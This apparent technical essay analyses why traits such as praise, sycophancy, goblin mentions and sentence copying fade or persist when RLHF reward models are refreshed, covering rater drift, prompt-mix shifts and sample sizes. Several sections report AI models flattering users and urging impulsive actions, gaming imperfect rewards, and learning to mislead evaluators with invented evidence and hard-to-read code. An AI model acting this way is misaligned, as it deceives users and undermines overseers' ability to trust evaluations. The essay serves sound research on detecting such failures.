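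No one seems to have tested the conjecture. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own queries. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their personal information in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. People evidently don't welcome every kind of personal attention in answers to their own queries, but no independent raters judged the same pairs, and tailoring an answer is not the same as agreeing with a mistake. It would be easy to test the conjecture directly by giving identical pairs to the people who wrote the queries and to strangers.

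The best-known case involving user feedback is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward it.

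Before the release, users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

Here users and OpenAI's expert testers apparently judged the same model differently. If OpenAI had replaced the users' ratings with the testers' comparisons and sycophancy had then faded, that would have shown a difference between users and experts.

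It is unclear how much the user ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison in which only the thumbs signal changed. A thumbs-up is also a different measurement from a choice between two answers.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. A user may enjoy a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next month. Asking the same users later could therefore change the labels as much as asking different people, and it would be hard to call either rating the user's only true preference.

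### Anchor pairs and mixed sessions

The simplest check is to have raters label the same anchor pairs in every round, hidden among ordinary pairs so that nobody treats them with special care. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this on a small scale, adding 40 earlier items to each annotator's queue in each batch under new identifiers. In the main set, one annotator gave the same label to 76% of the repeated items, and the other to 84%.

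Developers have to choose the anchors without looking at the original labels. Suppose raters have a 63.4% chance of choosing praise in every mixed pair, and a developer builds the anchor set from 500 pairs where praise won and 200 where it lost. Praise won 71% of the original comparisons in this set, but it will win only about 63% when raters label the pairs again. Its win rate will appear to fall by eight points even though the raters have not changed. Developers also should not use only pairs on which everyone agreed, because clear preferences are the least likely to change.

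The most direct test of raters' attitudes to praise is a set of anchor pairs whose answers differ only in their praise. Some pairs with one obviously better answer are also useful, because raters who start getting these wrong have become careless. If raters' choices change only on the praise pairs, that suggests their view of praise has changed.

Mixing old and new pairs in one session ensures that any drift in the raters affects both sets equally, though it does not prevent the drift. In the "rather than" study, one annotator marked 11.5% of uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later one, which would fit growing sensitivity to the phrase, but the other annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Items from all sources appeared in random order within each set, so these changes were less likely to distort comparisons between sources than to distort the rates themselves.

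A mixed session can itself affect ratings, because how common something is in a batch can change how readily people object to it. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore kept some older uses in a batch made up mostly of recent ones. Raters who originally saw praise in 10% of answers may judge the same anchor differently when half the answers around it begin with a compliment. To detect this, developers can give the anchors to a second group of raters who see them only among the reference policy's answers. Comparing the two groups also helps to measure weariness, although anyone who uses chatbots may already be weary of compliments.

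#### Separating the people from the date

If some of the original raters are still available, their labels can help show whether the overall rate changed because the pool has different people in it or because individual raters changed their judgements. Suppose the original pool chose praise in 63.4% of the anchor pairs. In the second round, half the labels come from returning raters, who choose praise 63% of the time, and half from new raters, who choose it 57% of the time, so the overall rate falls to 60%. If the returning raters also chose praise about 63% of the time in the first round, nearly all of the fall comes from hiring different people. Comparing the returning raters with the whole original pool would be unreliable, since raters who stay for a year may never have been typical of it.

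New instructions usually reach all raters on the same day, so comparing the ratings of people who were in both the old and new pools cannot isolate the instructions' effect. Researchers can measure that effect by giving the old instructions to a randomly chosen half of today's raters. This takes little extra work, and without it, the effect of a new paragraph about tone in the guidelines could be mistaken for a change in the raters' taste.

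A statistical model can combine these comparisons. For rater $i$, mixed pair $j$ and date $t$, a simple version is

$$\text{log-odds of choosing praise} = s_j + a_i + d_t$$

where $s_j$ is how strongly the pair favours the answer with praise, $a_i$ is the rater's personal leaning towards praise and $d_t$ is a shift that affects everyone on that date. Exam boards use related models to correct for strict and lenient markers, and some versions let a marker's strictness change over time. General strictness matters less in a comparison, because a strict rater is strict about both answers. What matters is whether a rater leans towards the trait.

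The model can separate these effects only if the data connect the two rounds. If every rater worked in only one round, adding 0.1 to the leaning of every second-round rater and subtracting 0.1 from that round's date effect would fit the labels equally well. The same problem arises with $s_j$ if no pair appears in both rounds. Returning raters and anchor pairs connect the rounds, and collecting more labels without them would not solve the problem.

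The date effect covers everything that changed for all raters at once, including the interface. Adding the time since a session began would help test for tiredness, and adding the share of distressing prompts a rater has just seen would do the same for the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe. Raters also need time to settle in. Research on people who score classroom teaching found that their standards drift most in their first days and can keep drifting for nearly two years, so comparing experienced raters with newcomers in their first week would exaggerate the difference.

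None of these checks can detect a mistake that raters made in both rounds. For example, if raters were too easily impressed by praise both times, their ratings of the anchors will look stable.

### How many labels the check needs

Small shifts take a lot of labels to detect. To distinguish a share $p_1$ from a share $p_2$ with an 80% chance of success, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

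$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent labels. For 63.4% and 60%, that comes to about 3,200 per group. The earlier figure of 800 was for comparing one set of labels with a fixed prediction, at two standard errors. Here both shares are estimates, which doubles the requirement. A difference of exactly two standard errors would also be missed about half the time, and raising the chance of success to 80% roughly doubles the number again.

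Relabelling the same pairs reduces the number needed, because one batch can't happen to contain better praising answers than the other. The numerator is then approximately the share of pairs whose label changes. If 32% change, as in the three-day repeat, about 2,200 pairs are enough, and the first set of labels already exists. If different people relabel the pairs, more labels will usually change, so the number needed will fall by less.

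Clustering works in the opposite direction. Eighty labels from one person who dislikes compliments contain less information about raters in general than one label from each of eighty people. If each rater contributes $m$ labels and the correlation between labels from the same rater is $\rho$, the required number is multiplied by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The correlation in this table is an assumption:

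| Arrangement | Labels needed per round |
|---|---|
| Different pairs, every label independent | 3,200 |
| Same pairs, 32% of labels change | 2,200 |
| Same pairs, 20% of labels change | 1,400 |
| Different pairs, 20 labels per rater, $\rho = 0.05$ | 6,200 |
| Different pairs, 80 labels per rater, $\rho = 0.05$ | 15,800 |

With a correlation of 0.05, forty raters cannot supply more information than 800 independent labels, however long they work. Matching 3,200 independent labels would take at least 160 raters. Having the same raters label both rounds avoids much of this loss because their stable likes and dislikes cancel out, but the variation in how much each rater has changed remains.

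The same formula applies to people who share a workplace. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one label, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The multiplier is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels give about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has published the real correlation among RLHF raters, so a developer would have to estimate it from their own data.

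Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the raters are stable, unless the sample was large. Even with 3,200 independent labels per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 percentage points. If the rate at which raters chose praise fell by that much, from 63.4% to 61%, a policy trained with an optimisation strength of 4 would praise in 40% of its answers instead of 50%. With 800 labels per group, the margin is 4.8 points, and a drop of that size could go undetected while lowering the policy's rate to 31%.

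Checking for rater drift takes far fewer labels when the fade is large. Suppose praise drops from 50% of answers to 12% after a refresh. If a change in the raters were the only cause, the rate at which they chose praise would have to have fallen from 63.4% to about 51%. About 260 independent labels per group would probably reveal a shift of that size. Developers can therefore calculate how much rater drift would explain the observed fade, then collect enough labels to detect that much.

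## Checking whether the prompts changed

Even raters who have not changed will choose differently if they judge answers to different prompts. The five arms avoid this by using the same prompts throughout, but a developer refreshing a live product's reward model may well sample recent user prompts, which change over time. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI data from 100,000 anonymised conversations showing that the work-related share of consumer ChatGPT messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. The mix of users changes too. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

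A new prompt mix can be misleading because it can change how often a trait appears even if the policy hasn't changed, and it can change what the refreshed reward model learns. Research on repeated rounds mostly doesn't address either effect. Wolf and colleagues drew on the same set of instructions in every round, and the theory in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) assumes a fixed distribution over prompts.

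### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Sort the prompts into types. Let $w_k$ be the share of prompts of type $k$, and $r_k$ the rate at which the policy shows the trait on them. The overall rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

If $R$ falls, either the policy shows the trait less often on some types of prompt, or users now send more prompts of the types where the trait was always rare.

The rates can differ a lot between types of prompt. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points, and the average for all other topics was about 6.8%. Even if Claude remained just as sycophantic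 on each topic, doubling the share of relationship conversations would raise the overall rate to about 11%, and halving it would lower the rate to about 8%.

The overall rate can even fall while the rate rises on every type of prompt, as in this invented example:

| Prompt type | Old share | Old rate of praise | New share | New rate of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 60% | 70% | 20% | 75% |
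| Coding | 40% | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| All prompts | 100% | 46% | 100% | 27% |

Praise became five points more common on both types, but the total fell by 19 points because most of the new prompts are about coding. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the refresh had worked.

### OpenAI's goblins

One trait that depended heavily on the type of prompt was the habit OpenAI's models developed of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the history. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.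 The rise did not seem especially alarming at the time, but users and employees noticed a bigger one with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI then found that the goblin mentions came mostly from one kind of prompt. ChatGPT users could pick a personality, and the one called Nerdy added standing instructions for the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it.

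OpenAI next audited the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher. This difference, called the reward gap here, was positive in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that goblins turned up more often on high-scoring tasks.

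That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions increased during training under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Some of the examples were outputs of earlier models, including outputs that mentioned goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

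OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company attributes the drop to the retirement. How large a drop should one expect from that alone? The other 97.5% of responses had contained 33.3% of the mentions, so their rate, relative to the old overall rate, was

$$\frac{0.333}{0.975} \approx 0.34$$

Removing the Nerdy traffic leaves the overall rate of goblin mentions at about 34% of its former level, even if the model behaves as before on every remaining prompt. The result is the same if Nerdy users switch to the default personality and see goblins as often as everyone else. If OpenAI had refreshed a reward model in the same week, researchers could have wrongly attributed the two-thirds fall to the refresh.

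The same arithmetic applies to the original rise. At the rates later found for GPT-5.4, an increase in Nerdy's share of responses from zero to 2.3% would be enough to raise goblin mentions by 175%, so the November figure alone could not show that the policy had changed. The counts during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, are much better evidence that it had.

Goblin mentions then rose again between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality. This happened because GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The company has since removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also added an instruction against mentioning goblins for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which lowers the count without changing the model.

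The audit showed that a reward favoured the creature words, and the training counts make it very likely that this reward caused the habit. Neither shows whether people liked the goblins. Users who asked for a playful, nerdy personality might have enjoyed them, at least at first. OpenAI did not report refreshing the reward model with new human comparisons or doing a parallel training run without the Nerdy reward. It also changed the reward and the training data together, so either change could explain a decline in the habit in a later model.

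### What new prompts teach the reward model

Suppose raters choose praise in 65% of mixed pairs about personal advice but in only 45% of those about coding. The reward model is too simple to distinguish the two, so it learns one bonus for praise everywhere. If three quarters of its mixed pairs concern personal advice, raters choose praise in 60% of them overall, which in the original praise example led to praise in 36% of answers. If only one quarter do after the refresh, raters choose praise in 50% of the pairs, and the rate of praise in answers returns to the reference policy's 10%. The change in prompts caused this drop, not the current policy's responses or a change in the raters' tastes.

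Freezing the prompts does not completely prevent this, because the share of each prompt type matters among the mixed pairs, where only one of the two answers contains praise. Suppose half of the prompts are about coding and half ask for personal advice, and the current policy praises in 50% of its coding answers and 98% of its personal advice. Random pairs will be mixed 50% of the time for coding but only 3.9% of the time for personal advice, so coding will supply 93% of the mixed pairs. Developers should therefore select mixed pairs so that each type of prompt has the same share in every arm.

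Experiments confirm that the prompts used to build a preference dataset affect the results of training. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) used one Llama model to generate two preference datasets, one from real users' prompts and the other from synthetic prompts. Training on the dataset from real users' prompts led to higher rewards and win rates on held-out user prompts. The experiments measured general quality rather than a specific trait.

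*RewardBench 2* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Performance dropped significantly when a reward model had learned from a different distribution of prompts than the policy trained on. The two preference datasets presumably also differed in their responses and labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of prompts less cleanly. Starting the reward model from a different base model than the policy lowered performance even more.

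Checking the new reward model on unrelated prompts may not reveal the problem. Shang and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy on a separate benchmark correlated negatively with how good the policies trained on them were. Accuracy on the policy's own training prompts was a substantially better guide.

The scale of the scores can also vary with the prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reward scores had different distributions in different task domains. Developers should therefore keep the prompts in their normalisation set fixed when the prompt mix changes.

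### Frozen prompts and common weights

Developers can keep the prompts constant by running every policy on a frozen evaluation set, a stored sample of prompts that includes any standing instructions and earlier turns. However, a frozen set can only reveal a trait on the kinds of prompt it contains. For *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post from late April 2026, a tester asked several GPT models a few short questions, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what it would discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. The tester counted this as evidence against RLHF as the origin of the model's habit of mentioning goblins, but OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward.

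None of those questions included a request for a playful style. A reader who had requested a wry sense of humour in their instructions reported goblins in every other turn of one conversation. The sample was also small. Zero goblins in ten answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% on that prompt.

If developers choose prompts because the trait appeared on them, the trait can seem to fade when it hasn't, just as it can when they choose anchor pairs by their original labels. Developers who choose prompts this way have to rerun the old policy on the frozen prompts instead of relying on its stored answers.

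Anthropic tested new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, giving each model part of the conversation as if it were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 had about half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Anthropic says that without a counterfactual it cannot tell how much its new training data contributed. Continuing a sycophantic conversation makes it harder for a model to change course, so this kind of test could understate a drop in sycophancy that would be obvious if the model handled the conversation from the first message.

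When the only data come from live use, developers can reweight the rates to a common mix. They choose one set of shares $w_k^*$ and apply it to both policies:

$$R^* = \sum_k w_k^*\, r_k$$

Demographers do the same to compare death rates between countries with different age structures. In the earlier example, praise rises from 46% to 51% with the old mix of prompts and from 22% to 27% with the new one, so the misleading fall disappears. If praise had risen on one type of prompt and fallen on the other, the direction of the overall change could depend on the chosen mix, so developers should also publish the rates for each type.

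Rare prompt types need extra samples because a random sample contains too few of them. Among 1,000 random ChatGPT responses from before the Nerdy personality was retired, about 25 would have used it. A trait rate of 50% measured on 25 responses has a standard error of ten percentage points. Sampling several hundred prompts of each type and applying the weights afterwards gives a much more precise estimate.

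Reweighting works only if the mix of prompts within each type stays the same. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the guidance conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of the others. If people pushed back less often in conversations about relationships, the sycophancy rate there would probably fall even if the model didn't change.

### Crossing prompts with reward models

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated the effect of a new model from that of new prompts. They analysed attempts by 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator, either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. They then ran each group's prompts on both models in the same period, so that later changes to the models could not affect the comparison.

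Running the old prompts on the new model produced 51% of the total improvement in the pictures, and then switching to the new prompts produced the other 48% (the shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding). But the new prompts brought no significant benefit on the old model. If the team had counted the change of prompts first, they would have attributed about 12% of the improvement to the prompts and 88% to the model. A single percentage for "the effect of the prompts" can therefore be misleading, and it is better to report all four combinations of old and new prompts and models.

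For a refresh, the simplest version trains one policy on the old reward model and another on the new one, then tests both on old and new prompts. This separates the effect of the reward model from that of the test prompts. But the new reward model may differ from the old one only because its comparisons used new prompts. A fully crossed version therefore collects comparisons of both the reference policy's and the current policy's responses on both sets of prompts. Today's raters judge everything, and all the policies train on the same blend of prompts. These results are invented:

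| Comparisons behind the reward model | Praise on old test prompts | Praise on new test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's responses to old prompts | 50% | 30% |
| Current policy's responses to old prompts | 46% | 27% |
| Reference policy's responses to new prompts | 22% | 14% |
| Current policy's responses to new prompts | 20% | 12% |

Most of the fall in praise from 50% (top left) to 12% (bottom right) comes from the new prompts. Using them in the comparisons lowers praise by 15 to 28 points, and testing on them accounts for most of the rest. Showing raters the current policy's responses lowers it by four points at most. A developer who had only the top left and bottom right figures might well blame exploitation instead. Edited pairs on both sets of prompts would show whether raters like praise less on the new prompts, or whether comparisons on the new prompts corrected an error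 in the reward model that comparisons on the old ones had left in place.

With five seeds, this takes 20 policy training runs. Testing each policy on a second set of prompts takes little compute by comparison, so a developer who cannot do all the runs should at least do this test.

### Users who leave or adapt

A trait can itself change the prompts a product receives. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models users who are more likely to leave when a system makes errors for them. Poorly served groups shrink, so later versions fit the remaining users better, which makes the imbalance worse. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) extends this kind of model to several systems that keep retraining on their current users.

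The mechanism could easily apply to praise from chatbots, although neither work is about them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with 2,405 participants, who rated validating assistants higher for preference and trust. People who dislike validation may be the first to stop using such assistants.

Suppose half of a product's users choose praise in 80% of mixed pairs and the other half choose it in 40%, for an average of 60%. If 10% of the first group and 50% of the second leave, the remaining users choose praise in about 66%. If the remaining users also supply the comparisons for a refresh, the predicted rate of praise after retraining is 60%, instead of the 36% predicted with the original users, although nobody has changed their mind. The departures could therefore hide a decline in praise.

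Other users stay and adapt. People tired of compliments may tell the assistant to leave them out, which lowers the rate in live traffic while the policy stays the same. Such adaptation can be quick. In the image experiment, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer on average than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the difference grew over ten attempts. The product may also alter prompts without users knowing. For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote the prompts this way before they reached DALL-E 3, which removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. Developers should therefore store the prompts the model received, which may differ from what users typed.

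The best protection against a change in prompts is to randomly assign users to the old or the new policy during the same weeks and compare the two policies' answers to users' first messages. Later messages also depend on how users reacted to the policy and which users stayed.

### Prompt types missing from the refresh

If the new comparisons leave out a type of prompt, praise may persist on those prompts and fade everywhere else. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning. Training on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 25% when an instruction asked for the answer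 as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding examples.

They also tried training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, which is closer to a repair. Misaligned answers almost vanished on the standard questions. With the coding instruction, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, but still only 0.41% of the total, and were concentrated in two of the eight questions. These experiments didn't involve a reward model, so they show only that a correction can depend on the kind of prompt, not how often that would happen in a refresh.

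The goblin habit spread from Nerdy prompts to ordinary ones, so training on one type of prompt can affect others. But a developer cannot assume that a correction will spread as far as the habit did. The evaluation set should include types of prompt missing from the refresh, especially any that resemble the prompts on which the trait first appeared. If praise fades in chats but continues in coding sessions, the result applies only to chats until the developers collect comparisons on coding prompts and train again.

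## Why a trait can survive the refresh

If the policy still praises after retraining, that does not establish that raters like praise, even when the new comparisons cover the right prompts and the raters have not changed. In an early refresh experiment on a language model, one habit outlasted 19 refreshes, and the researchers could not tell whether their raters really wanted it.

### A copying habit that outlasted 19 refreshes

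Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, on two kinds of task. In the style tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. In the summarisation tasks, it summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Paid raters picked the best of four outputs each time.

The team compared two ways of collecting the same number of labels. In offline collection, raters judged only the original model's outputs. In online collection, they kept judging the current policy's outputs while the team retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

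Online collection made no clear difference to style. With 5,000 labels each, raters preferred the online policy in 50% of the cheerful continuations and 52% of the descriptive ones. With 60,000 labels each, online collection seemed to improve summaries. Raters preferred the online policy on Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results, which also gives 65% for news. These gains are uncertain because training runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, for example, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

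The offline Reddit policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. The online policy mostly avoided this by copying whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news.

The policy copied selectively. In news summaries, it reused the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a preamble such as "Fully charged:". On Reddit, the figures were 28.3% overall and 0.2% for posts that began with a greeting or a filler word. The original model also skipped preambles, so training against the reward model may have added only the copying.

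A shortage of mixed pairs probably doesn't explain why the habit survived. Throughout training, the team showed raters some sets with two outputs from the original model, which copied much less, and two from the current policy. The reward model could also be trained on these judgements. Raters therefore had regular chances to reject copying but didn't do so.

### Preference or shortcut?

Ziegler's team offered two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Of the 30 summaries they checked from each dataset, the copying policy's were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 in each for the original model. Raters had instructions to mark down information that did not appear in the text but none about copying, so a careful rater could follow them and still choose the copied summary.

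But accuracy alone does not easily explain why raters preferred the copying policy to human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The team's other explanation is that some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Recognising a copied sentence is quicker than reading the post closely enough to check a paraphrase.

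The raters' agreement rates are weak evidence of a shared habit of this kind. According to the paper's appendix, two raters picked the same Reddit summary 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so 38% of the time. On cheerful continuations, however, raters agreed with researchers slightly more often than with one another. The samples were also small, and the main text gives 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers, so either the main text or the appendix is wrong.

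*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a follow-up at OpenAI, provides better evidence. The researchers trained raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the raters agreed with them. Raters and researchers agreed on 77% of two-way comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Under these conditions, summaries that simply copied text from Reddit posts did poorly. On news articles, raters still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, and when the researchers checked this result themselves, they generally agreed with the raters.

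A rater shortcut therefore fits the Reddit result better, while a real preference is a good explanation for much of the news result. The follow-up also filtered the posts and used shorter summaries, so closer training of raters may not explain the whole difference on Reddit. A more direct test would have given raters a copied summary and an equally accurate paraphrase, with enough time to check both.

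Under both explanations, copying would survive any number of refreshes with the same raters. Ziegler's team called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it, because training encourages the policy to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

### Looking at the refreshed reward model

Before retraining the policy, developers can compute the refreshed reward model's gap for the trait. If the gap is positive, the raters and the comparisons are worth checking. If the gap has vanished but the trait remains after retraining, the cause is more likely the policy or its earlier training.

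| Why the trait persists | New reward gap | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer it | Positive | Have raters judge edited pairs, with ample time |
| It misleads raters | Positive | Have experts relabel pairs using verified answers |
| Too few mixed pairs | Often positive | Count them and collect more |
| Old comparisons outweigh new ones | Positive | Train a reward model on the new ones alone |
| The continued policy no longer tries alternatives | Near zero | Restart from the reference policy |
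| Fine-tuning examples contain it | Near zero | Search the examples and measure the reference policy |
| Training selects for noise in the scores | Near zero on average | Average several reward models |

A trait can have several causes at once. For example, a policy may have learned to praise from its fine-tuning examples, and its raters may also like praise.

Causes in the comparison data are the easiest to rule out. Suppose a developer adds 5,000 new comparisons to 30,000 old ones. The reference policy praised the user in 10% of its answers, so about 5,400 of the old pairs are mixed, meaning only one of the two answers contains praise. Raters chose the answer with praise in 63.4% of those pairs because praise often came with more thorough answers. The current policy praises in half of its answers, which gives 2,500 new mixed pairs, and raters are indifferent to praise in these. If the reward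 model learns a single bonus for praise, it will fit the pooled share of 59%. With an optimisation strength of 4, praise then falls from 50% of answers to 33%. Training on the new comparisons alone would have reduced it to 10%, the reference policy's rate.

Pooling old and new comparisons produced the best policies in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, but it can also preserve an old error and so interfere with the diagnosis. A developer can use the pooled reward model for the product and train another on only the new comparisons for the diagnosis, provided that those include enough mixed pairs.

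### Raters who favour agreement

Researchers have studied raters' preferences more closely for sycophancy than for any other trait. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict raters' choices from those features. Any single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

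The same team ran an experiment on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, the researchers sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time on the hardest ones.

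Sharma and colleagues point out that more human feedback could repair the reward model if raters reliably preferred corrections. Their results suggest that more feedback would work for easy misconceptions, but that non-expert feedback might not eliminate sycophancy on hard ones. A refresh with similar raters has the same limitation.

Later work from Meta qualifies the claim that raters like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human majority labels on about 92% of test items. In all three of the human preference datasets they examined, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but the differences were small:

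| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement involved claims that deserved it, such as valid factual ones. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

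Small preferences can have large effects after optimisation. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of the pairs where the answers differed in agreeableness, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36. With an optimisation strength of 4, that gap would raise a trait from 10% of answers to about 31%. The gap in Community Alignment would raise it to only 14%. These figures are rough illustrations, because the answers also differed in other ways, but they suggest that a refresh could preserve agreeableness or largely remove it, depending on the raters.

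Agreement could also survive even if no rater approved a false claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model a general link between agreement and reward. New comparisons with the same balance of claims would teach that link again. Developers should therefore calculate the reward gap separately for true and false claims, and include enough false ones in the refresh.

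### Answers that mislead raters

Raters may also choose a response because it misleads them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. The policies answered questions about long stories or wrote programs, and the researchers knew which outputs were correct. For the stories, 35 experienced readers saw the passage, the question, two possible answers and the policy's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after training.

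The team trained one story policy on a reward model built for the task and another on a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks that people made in a pilot study. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but people approved the outputs more often. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output, on problems that both versions of the policy got wrong:

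| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness does not seem to explain why people were misled. They used the full three minutes on the stories before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained story policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. The flawed rewards were probably responsible, because policies that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often when their output was wrong.

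The realism of the training is seriously disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The policy saw only the beginning of each story, which lacked enough information to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. A policy trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to the policy and the general reward model, and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the new base model but the old restrictions, accuracy stayed close to chance.

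Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that shortened inputs are common in practice. They added that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either.

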